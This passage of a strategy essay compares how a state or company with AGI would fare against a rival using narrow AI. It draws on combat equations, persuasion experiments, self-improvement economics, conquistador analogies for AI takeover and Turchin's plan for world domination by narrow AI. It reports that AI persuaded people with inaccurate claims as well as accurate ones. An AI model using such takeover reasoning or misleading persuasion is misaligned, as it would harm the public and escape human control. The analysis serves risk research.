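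He also thinks that leaders can use AI advice without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can offer a list of excellent options instead. The leaders wouldn't have to tell it how they weigh lives against money. It could discard any option that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and leave the rest for them to choose from. A leader in a hurry could glance down the list and follow instinct. Leaders could also approve a strategy that gives their subordinates great freedom in an emergency.

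Drexler asked whether competition would force leaders to hand strategy over to AI, not whether they could beat a rival that had an AGI. He writes that surprises demanding a superhumanly fast change of strategy are "likely to be rare", particularly for leaders who have had superintelligent-quality advice. A narrow-AI actor wouldn't have that advice, so its people would have to list the options themselves unless it had an orchestrator that could do it.

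The arrangement Drexler recommends, in which AI suggests and people choose, is also close to the one that did badly in the experiments. But those experiments needed tasks that researchers could score, such as spotting fake reviews, whereas Drexler has in mind decisions with ambiguous criteria that depend partly on what the leaders want.

Surprises may be rare in ordinary politics but common against an opponent who creates them deliberately. Suppose the AGI actor's plan consists of many fast moves, each depending on the result of the last. The number of times that human strategists can change course before it ends is roughly:

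chances to decide = (number of moves × time per move) / time needed for a decision

A plan of twelve five-minute moves takes an hour. If the leaders need six hours to meet and decide, the plan is over before they make a decision. If each move instead takes a month of factory work and the leaders meet weekly, they have about 52 chances to decide. These numbers are invented, but the fast case is plausible for computer networks, financial markets and rumours, and the slow one for armies, industry and alliances.

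A plan made entirely of fast moves also needs lasting effects to succeed. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers and engineers can restore a network from backups, so a side that was losing after the first hour might recover in a month. It might not recover if the fast moves had disabled its nuclear forces or started a war.

Orders approved in advance solve the problem only for moves that somebody foresaw. An AGI could look for moves that the standing orders handle badly, much as the attacking program did with KataGo. Automatic responses can also go wrong without an attacker. Branwen says people at the trading firm Knight Capital had trouble stepping in before the losses mounted, because firms in that business cannot afford to have many people supervising each trade.

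The AGI actor's leaders may be equally slow. Drexler expects senior officials everywhere to keep their authority over strategy unless somebody removes them by force. Such a government would carry out tactics at an AGI's speed but would still wait for cabinet meetings before changing its strategy. It could avoid the delay by letting the AGI decide, but it would then risk losing power to the AGI, which Aguirre considers a serious risk.

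### Speed in a political argument

In persuasion, speed might seem unimportant and human experience valuable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities that compared how well people and AI systems persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The AI systems were general models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

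The researchers gave the human side considerable help. They ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find talented persuaders and recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

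| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over three experiments. The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI's.

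The AI normally wrote about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead to the amount of information the AI could supply, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

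At a human pace, these general models were about as persuasive as the best people in the study, and the rest of their advantage came from speed and volume. A human-level AGI might have a similar lead in other fields that reward fast writing. But the debaters had no AI help during the conversations, so the study did not test people with narrow tools. A program that drafted their replies might have let them keep up, but a program that could argue about any policy would be a language model, and hardly narrow.

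In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, compared with donations after an unrelated conversation.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also volunteers willing to talk for a quarter of an hour, and an AGI might find it hard to reach people who were not. Being more persuasive would probably be most valuable just before an election or a vote on going to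 war. In a rivalry lasting decades, it would matter mainly if the AGI could keep talking to the same people.

### Copies: how many minds each side has

A country needs about twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but the owner of an AGI can start another copy as soon as there is a computer to run it on. A copy can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40. If each copy does work of human quality:

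equivalent full-time staff = copies × speed relative to a person × 168 / 40

A thousand copies at human speed would do the work of 4,200 people, which a large company could match. A hundred thousand copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 4.2 million, which only a few countries could match in skilled staff. The result depends on how much computing power the owner has, which could grow during the contest.

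Copies are most valuable when a great deal of work has to happen at once. For example, trying to persuade each of 50 million voters in a 14-minute conversation would take about 11.7 million hours. To do this with people in the month before an election, a government would need about 73,000 full-time persuaders, who would cost about £1.6 billion at the £140 an hour that the canvassers received. A rich state could afford that but would have trouble finding so many skilled people for one month. Over several years, a staff of a few thousand could hold the same number of conversations.

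The formula exaggerates what copies can do in other kinds of work. It assumes that they can divide a job without getting in each other's way, but Kim and colleagues found that teams of AI agents did much worse than a single agent when each step depended on earlier ones. Copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies could check a thousand contracts quickly, but if one misjudged a foreign leader, the others probably would too, whereas people with different careers and backgrounds might disagree.

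OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an early example of copies at work. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. Before June the agents' total had been less than the humans'. These figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did. The copies also cost money to run. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

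### How much do general systems still depend on people?

OpenAI's agents still needed human help, according to the same report. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided when to enlarge, pause or release a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

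OpenAI had better general AI than almost anyone, yet it still relied on people for planning and judgement. A narrow-AI actor would also have to rely on people for both. If a finished AGI had the same weakness, both sides would have to wait for people at the same points, and the narrow-AI actor's slowness would be less of a disadvantage.

The figure is an imperfect measure of how much the agents depended on people. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and an intervention could be anything from a small correction to a rescue. There is also no human comparison, and a new employee given an eight-hour task would probably ask a question or receive a correction too, so frequent intervention does not by itself show that the agents were below human level. The small amount of planning they did does not show that they could not plan, since researchers may have preferred to do it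 themselves.

The dependence may also not last. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. If agents come to need less help, the AGI actor will stop being limited by people sooner than its rival, which has no general system to take over their work.

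## Can more resources make up for a capability gap?

Even if AI agents come to need less human help, a rival without them might have far more people, factories and money. Since the First World War, military theorists have used simple equations to estimate how much a larger force can offset better quality. Economists have similar formulas for how spending affects the chance of winning a contest. Both sets of formulas treat the two sides' abilities as fixed. But the abilities of an AGI actor (again, a government or company that commands an AGI, which is roughly human-level at the start) might double several times in a few years.

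### Numbers against quality

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two armies destroy each other. In these equations, an army's quality is the rate at which each of its soldiers puts enemy soldiers out of action. The value of having more soldiers depends on how the armies fight.

If soldiers fight a series of duels, as they might with swords in a narrow pass, any extra soldiers have to wait their turn. Lanchester's linear law then applies:

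fighting strength = quality × number

*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies a linear law to modern artillery too, when the guns shell an area without aiming at particular targets. A bigger army has more guns but also gives the enemy's shells more to hit, and the two effects cancel out.

If every soldier can see and shoot at any enemy, the square law applies:

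fighting strength = quality × number²

Numbers count twice here because a bigger army fires more shots and also splits the enemy's fire among more targets. In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) derives the law by assuming that each army loses soldiers at a rate equal to the enemy's quality times the enemy's number. The difference between the two fighting strengths therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so only the army that starts with the greater strength can win.

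Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 2,000. Under the linear law, the smaller army needs twice the quality to match the larger one, since 2 × 1,000 = 1 × 2,000. Under the square law, it needs four times the quality, since 4 × 1,000² = 1 × 2,000². *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) notes that at exactly four times the quality the two armies wipe each other out, so the smaller one needs slightly more to win. In MacKay's example, the smaller army is three times as good as one twice its size, but in the equations it loses and the larger army keeps half its soldiers.

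A narrow-AI actor with more equipment would therefore prefer fights that follow the square law. If it had ten times as many drones and all of them could attack at once, the AGI actor's drones would each have to be a hundred times as good to match them. If the drones fought one at a time, ten times as good would be enough. But an advantage in numbers may count for less in very large forces. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) describes a model that follows the square law for small forces and approaches the linear law as they grow. This could happen when a battlefield becomes too crowded for everyone to fight at once.

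### When the better side changes the fight

Both laws assume that quality stays constant and that no reinforcements arrive. A side with better judgement may be able to change the fight to one its opponent didn't prepare for. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes an ambush model in which the defenders take aim while the attackers fire into a general area. The fewer defenders in that area, the fewer of the attackers' shots hit anyone, so a small hidden force can hold out against a much larger one.

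Quality can also fall to zero. If the AGI actor found a way to jam the signals that control its rival's million drones, the drones would have no fighting strength under either law until the rival's engineers restored contact. Lanchester's laws are therefore a poor guide to an opponent whose main advantage is finding new ways to fight. But the larger side can also change how it fights. It might ignore the AGI actor's drones and attack the data centres that the AGI runs on, which are hard to hide or move.

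### From strength to the chance of winning

In Lanchester's equations the stronger army always wins, but real contests are less certain. Economists use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into a probability. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains the best-known type:

chance that A wins = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

A and B are the two sides' effective resources, meaning quantity adjusted for quality. The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in resources affects the outcome. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) attributes the simplest version, in which m is 1, to the economist Gordon Tullock. Only the ratio of A to B matters in Tullock's formula, so 200 tanks against 100 gives the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000. Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, studied a version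 that depends on the difference between A and B instead.

| A's advantage in effective resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 4 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 16 to 1 | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

When m is 1, each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) considers this version well suited to cybersecurity spending and competition between companies, where a side can gain a partial reward. In the Colonel Blotto game, by contrast, the side with the larger force on a battlefield always wins it. Nobody has estimated m for a contest with an AGI. If it is low, a narrow-AI actor could outspend its rival many times over and still have a serious chance of losing.

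### How long a head start lasts

Resources are worth less if the other side is growing faster. Suppose the narrow-AI actor starts with 16 times the AGI actor's effective resources, and the AGI actor's capacity doubles every four months relative to its rival's. The two sides are equal when the AGI actor has doubled its relative capacity four times, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. That takes 16 months. In general:

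time to parity = doubling time × log₂(starting advantage)

These figures are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Rival starts with 4 times the resources | 16 times | 256 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
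| 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months |

Doubling the narrow-AI actor's initial advantage from 16 times to 32 times, at enormous expense, would delay parity by only four months. With m at 1 and a 16-times advantage, its chance of winning would fall from 94 per cent at the start to 80 per cent after eight months, 50 per cent after 16 months and 20 per cent after two years. It would do better to slow the AGI actor's growth, or to act before the capability gap opened.

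The doubling time in the table is for the AGI actor's capacity relative to its rival's, so it also depends on how fast the narrow-AI actor grows. If the AGI actor's capacity doubles every four months and its rival's doubles every year, the AGI actor gains two doublings a year instead of three, and closing a 16-fold gap takes 24 months instead of 16. The type of fight also affects the time needed. To match an army 16 times as large by improving only the quality of its forces, an AGI actor would need 16 times the quality under the linear law but 256 times under the square law. With quality doubling every four months relative to the rival's, that would take 16 months and 32 months respectively.

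A constant doubling time is also a strong assumption. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 50% longer than the one before, parity would take about 32 months. If each later one instead took a third less time than the one before, parity would take under ten months.

### What the measurements of AI progress cover

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In its January update, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set of tasks. The update also lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

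The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the update that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of companies' computing spending. That prediction is hard to check. METR's list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that new models may appear late or not at all, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

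Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would not give the doubling time in the overtaking calculation. When the longest programming task a model can finish doubles from one day to two, its owner doesn't end up with twice as many missiles or allies.

AI companies also describe how much of their own work AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff first wrote all their own code, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents write whole files. But the amount of work AI does doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

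### Does AI progress sustain itself?

If better AI speeds up AI research, doubling times could keep getting shorter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

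return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. If the product is less than 1, progress slows once outside inputs stop growing. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. The constant doubling time in the overtaking calculation therefore requires either a product of exactly 1 or a continuing supply of extra people and computers.

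Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of better algorithms on AI ability at about 6.5, using a measure based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The remaining quantity must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

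Recent models seem to have fallen short of that. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points on the index since early 2025, so the gain in productivity was about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. The researchers think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

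The economists call their calculation very rough and think the feedback is getting stronger. They cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. In a note for METR (2026), two of them conclude that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

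A rival might not notice such an acceleration when it began. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI systems to the next. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. A narrow-AI actor that waited for clear signs of acceleration might therefore have much less time to respond than it expected.

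### What intelligence cannot supply by itself

Even if an AGI suggests a better chip, someone still has to make it. Research can also run short of physical inputs, such as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. A hundred thousand copies of an AGI would have far more ideas than today's researchers, but they would have to wait for computers to test them on.

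Amdahl's law applies to the cost of training too. If AI made half of the computation almost free, the total cost would fall by only half. Some parts of the work can also improve only so much. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, nobody can more than double its efficiency.

Some new algorithms may bring large gains only when developers also use more computing power. An AGI actor whose supply of chips had stopped growing might therefore find such algorithms but be unable to benefit from them. Limited electricity and political opposition could also slow it. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

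They also think acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities than in broad ones. AI could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. The AGI actor might then soon have far better software than its rival but no better judgement about a blockade, and it would still have to wait for factories.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) estimates that after AGI the stock of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, could double in about a year. At that rate, a narrow-AI actor with 16 times as much industry could keep its lead for four years, even if the AGI's research ability doubled every four months. But the AGI might find a way to win that doesn't depend on industry.

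### Could the AGI side outgrow everyone else?

The same article considers whether the leading country in AI could dominate the world economy without fighting. Countries' economies usually grow at roughly steady percentage rates, so a country that is twice as large as another stays twice as large if both grow equally fast. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more machines that do the work of people, and those machines would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with an equation:

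output at time t = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 a year, their outputs after 40 years are 10 and about 1.7. The larger country's output has grown from twice the smaller country's to about six times, although both follow the same equation. The equation cannot hold forever, because it eventually gives infinite output.

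Other countries could respond by forming a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had AGI, a bloc of all the other countries could outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output first. According to the article, this is plausible for a country far ahead in AI, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

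But no country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on companies in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines print the finest circuits. If the leader suddenly stopped trading, it would have to recreate much of this work, and everyone's output might temporarily fall by two thirds. The leader could accept the loss if it expected very fast growth afterwards.

The article presents copying as the most convincing objection. A rival can buy a new robot and take it apart, and spies and hackers can steal designs. American AI companies would also have good commercial reasons to help foreign manufacturers. If an American AI showed German workers how to make better robots in an existing German factory, the new machines would be in Germany. A narrow-AI actor could acquire much new technology this way. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to block profitable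 sales by its own companies.

A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks to become much rarer once AIs do the secret work, since no human employees would then know the important details. He thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A much larger actor with narrow AI could do either.

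The article also covers the case of a single company. If the company had $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world had $400 trillion, it would overtake everyone else after nine doublings, since $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion. Doing this in nine months would require its capital to double every month. At the estimated rate of one doubling a year, it would take almost nine years, during which governments could intervene or competitors catch up. The author later judged faster growth more plausible if AI first improved itself far beyond human level, but such an AI would be close to superintelligence.

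### Small armies that conquered empires

Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s suggest that a small force can sometimes defeat a far larger one. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to argue that an AI with few resources and only a moderate advantage might take over the world. His argument is mainly about an AGI acting for itself.

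Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. The Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, although some of his opponents had more cannons.

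Kokotajlo attributes these successes to better technology, strategy and diplomacy, but not to overwhelming superiority in any of them. The Spaniards' guns were slow to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. They had more experience of conquering unfamiliar peoples than those peoples had of resisting them.

Matthew Barnett, a commenter, objects that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and Barnett quotes an estimate that it killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. European powers also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans were already immune to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

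Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that the Spaniards would have faced enormous odds even if nine tenths of their opponents had died. Barnett answers that a society that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than nine tenths. He considers Afonso's campaign a weaker example because Afonso captured ports rather than whole civilisations. The timing of the smallpox epidemic gives Kokotajlo some support if he is right that it reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured the emperor and found allies. Both men relied on secondary sources.

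The conquistadors' local allies weaken the comparison with a tiny force more than disease does. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two armies may have been similar in size. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, estimates that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was local and makes these allies part of his argument. He describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle.

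These cases suggest that the starting ratio of resources can be misleading if a smaller AGI actor can recruit its opponent's subjects or rivals, but not that it could win without those recruits. Cortés found many peoples who already resented Aztec rule, and a narrow-AI actor with loyal allies and few internal enemies would leave an AGI fewer potential recruits. Some luck was also involved. Kokotajlo says that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes.

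Both sides in these wars had general intelligence, so the wars cannot show that generality defeats specialised ability. The conquerors' advantage included better ships, armour and cannons, which a narrow-AI actor might also have.

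## Could a lead in one narrow field settle the contest?

A narrow-AI actor might hope for a lead in one field so great that its weaknesses elsewhere stop mattering, although Cortés's better ships and armour were not enough without local allies. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin makes the most detailed case that such a lead is possible. He argues that a nuclear power could use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, then stop everyone else from building an AGI. It would win before any AGI existed, so its rivals in most of what follows are states and companies that do not yet have one.

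### Turchin's plan

Turchin assumes that nobody will find a way to build a safe superintelligence that improves itself, so somebody has to prevent one from appearing. No existing authority can watch every laboratory in the world. His plan therefore has four steps:

1. Gain an advantage and know that it is decisive.
2. Use it to take over the world.
3. Build a global surveillance system, which he calls "AI Police".
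4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it continue slowly along some safe path.

He presents this as what a hypothetical rational actor would do and says he does not recommend it. He thinks the most likely such actor is an intelligence service of the United States or China. It would already have secret data, large computers and the support of a nuclear-armed state, and it could learn from published research without publishing its own. He compares the American National Security Agency, with about 40,000 staff and a budget of around $10 billion, to Google, which had 72,000 employees in 2016.

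One of Turchin's routes is strategic planning. If someone could turn nuclear strategy into a formal game like Go, the country with the better program would win. He calls this the most straightforward route but not a likely one, because a perfect model of the world probably requires an AGI.

Another route is information dominance, which means learning an enemy's secrets, including where its weapons are, while protecting one's own. Ways to do this include codebreaking and analysing huge amounts of surveillance data. Narrow AI might also design cheaper and deadlier missiles and drones and help factories mass-produce them. In cyber conflict, it might cut an army's communications or interfere with the systems that control nuclear weapons.

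Only some of these would help with the third step. A system that watches foreign governments could be adapted fairly easily to watch AI researchers, but the owner of a program that wins wars would have to find another way to police research before the advantage ran out.

Turchin also relied on the trend at the time, in which narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged behind, giving a narrow-AI actor time to move first. General models have since overtaken specialised systems in programming and mathematics, and the best ones made public come from private companies. An intelligence service may secretly have better systems, but its skill at codebreaking would not show this.

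### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The "nanny" comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who originally proposed an AGI for the role rather than a narrow AI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its makers would give it fixed goals and a strong inhibition against changing them or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would prevent dangerous technologies for up to 200 years, then hand over to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel chose the metaphor because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

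Goertzel developed the idea in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The "Singularity" is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence grows far beyond human understanding. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if it did not happen within a few centuries, the most likely reason would be a loss of motivation. Goertzel offered the nanny as one way this could happen, since people might build it to postpone anything more powerful.

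Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) repeat this criticism and apply it to any nanny as intelligent as Goertzel's. Goertzel had already argued that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps its goals while redesigning itself. He may be right, but the nanny's makers would still have to trust something cleverer than themselves with the world's cameras and robots, and he concedes that it might misinterpret its goals.

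Turchin's narrow version avoids the objection by removing the general intelligence. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of nanny, from a surveillance network with little intelligence, through large data-driven systems and a network of narrow "AI police", up to Goertzel's design. At the lower levels, people make the important decisions, so the main danger comes from those people. Turchin warns that a world government with these powers could become totalitarian or corrupt, and that a very centralised surveillance system often has a blind spot at its centre.

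The policing would also have to be extremely thorough. Suppose 100 secret AGI projects were under way and the police had an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all 100 would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If they also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ten million programmers, they would have 100,000 innocent people to check. These figures are invented. Policing would be much easier while an AGI required an enormous data centre, because few groups could build one and satellites could see it. It would become harder if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed.

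### How long would the lead last?

Turchin expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than a year. He also thinks no single system would provide it, so the holder would have to combine and coordinate several. His plan therefore depends on a lead in several fields rather than one, joined to an existing nuclear arsenal and directed by people.

He says most of his routes would give a major strategic advantage, not a decisive one, and that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent its use would be. A year is also very little time to subdue every other country and install a surveillance system in every important laboratory.

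The side with the lead might not know it is ahead. Turchin points out that rivals can keep their abilities deliberately vague. If neither side knows who is ahead, both may hold back until the lead is gone. If one side acts on a mistaken belief that it has a decisive lead, it could start a world war. He therefore thinks information dominance has to come first, so that the side with the lead can see what everyone else has.

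### Codebreaking in the Second World War

Turchin's main historical example is how the Allies broke Enigma, the German armed forces' cipher machine. Polish mathematicians broke early versions in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain and France in 1939. Alan Turing and his colleagues then built electromechanical machines called bombes, which tested possible Enigma settings far faster than people could. A bombe did only this step of codebreaking. Its operators had to supply a guess at some of the words in a message, and other people had to translate the decrypted message and decide what it meant.

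Codebreaking was extremely valuable to the Allies, but they still needed armies to win the war. Harry Hinsley, who worked at the British codebreaking centre and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, estimated that codebreaking shortened the war by two years or more. Yet in May 1941 British commanders on Crete knew the German invasion plan from decoded messages and still lost the island. The Allies then needed four more years and the forces of the Soviet Union and the United States to defeat Germany.

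Turchin also uses the case to argue that the side with a lead in information can recognise it. He reasons that the Allies probably knew they were ahead because the Axis powers never mentioned codebreaking and did not start using harder codes. The history contradicts him on both points. German naval codebreakers read much of the traffic in the cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys in 1942 and early 1943, and the Allies were slow to realise it. In February 1942 German submarines began using an Enigma machine with an extra rotor, and British codebreakers could not read their messages for about ten months. Both sides overestimated the security of their own messages.

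Another difficulty is that an advantage in information is much better for winning battles than for making threats, because enemies who learn of it may be able to remove it. The Allies took great care to hide that they had broken German ciphers. For example, they would send a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they already knew about, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. If Germany had learned the truth, it could have changed its ciphers. Turchin thinks that a state with a decisive advantage could force its enemies to accept inspections without a war, but that it might first have to demonstrate that it could disarm them. Its enemies would learn from the demonstration what to fix.

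### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was about as large a lead in a single field as any country has ever had, and it lasted roughly four times as long as Turchin expects a lead in narrow AI to last. But it did not give the United States control of the world. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States and its allies responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal. During the same period, Communist forces won most of the Chinese civil war.

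The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 by the middle of 1948. It would also have needed bombers, bases and an occupying army to turn destroyed cities into lasting control. The owner of a narrow AI system could copy it in minutes, but would still have a limited number of missiles, drones or police to act on its output.

The Soviet Union also hid how far behind it was. Turchin notes that in 1947 it vaguely claimed that the secret of the bomb was no longer a secret. American intelligence, however, underestimated Soviet progress, and in 1949 still considered 1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet test. The test took place in August 1949, about four years earlier than expected. A country planning to use a temporary lead would have to know when that lead would end.

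Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government chose not to attack, so we can't know from this case what an attack would have achieved. But the decision shows that a technical lead is useless for domination if its holder finds the consequences of using it unacceptable. A government with a large lead in narrow AI would face the same choice, with less time to decide.

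### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

When the United States had a nuclear monopoly, nobody could strike back with nuclear weapons. Today a state that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would have to destroy or disable that power's second-strike forces, the weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. These include submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land.

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of military breakthrough. One gives "subnuclear dominance", the ability to defeat rivals in conflicts below the nuclear level while their nuclear weapons still deter attacks on their survival. The other gives a "strategic monopoly", which removes that nuclear deterrent as well. The paper suggests AI might help achieve a strategic monopoly through advances such as sensors that reveal submarines, systems that locate mobile launchers, and missile defences that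 can stop any weapons that survive a first strike. AI might also create elaborate deceptions that leave a government unsure whether it is under attack.

Most of these are narrow tasks. A program that picks out a submarine in sensor data doesn't need to do anything else, so a narrow-AI actor could in principle manage them without an AGI. But the system would have to work very well. A few surviving weapons can be enough to deter, so the attacker has to disable almost every one. In the terms used for networks of targets, this makes a nuclear arsenal close to a best-shot network.

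Suppose the defender has 200 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

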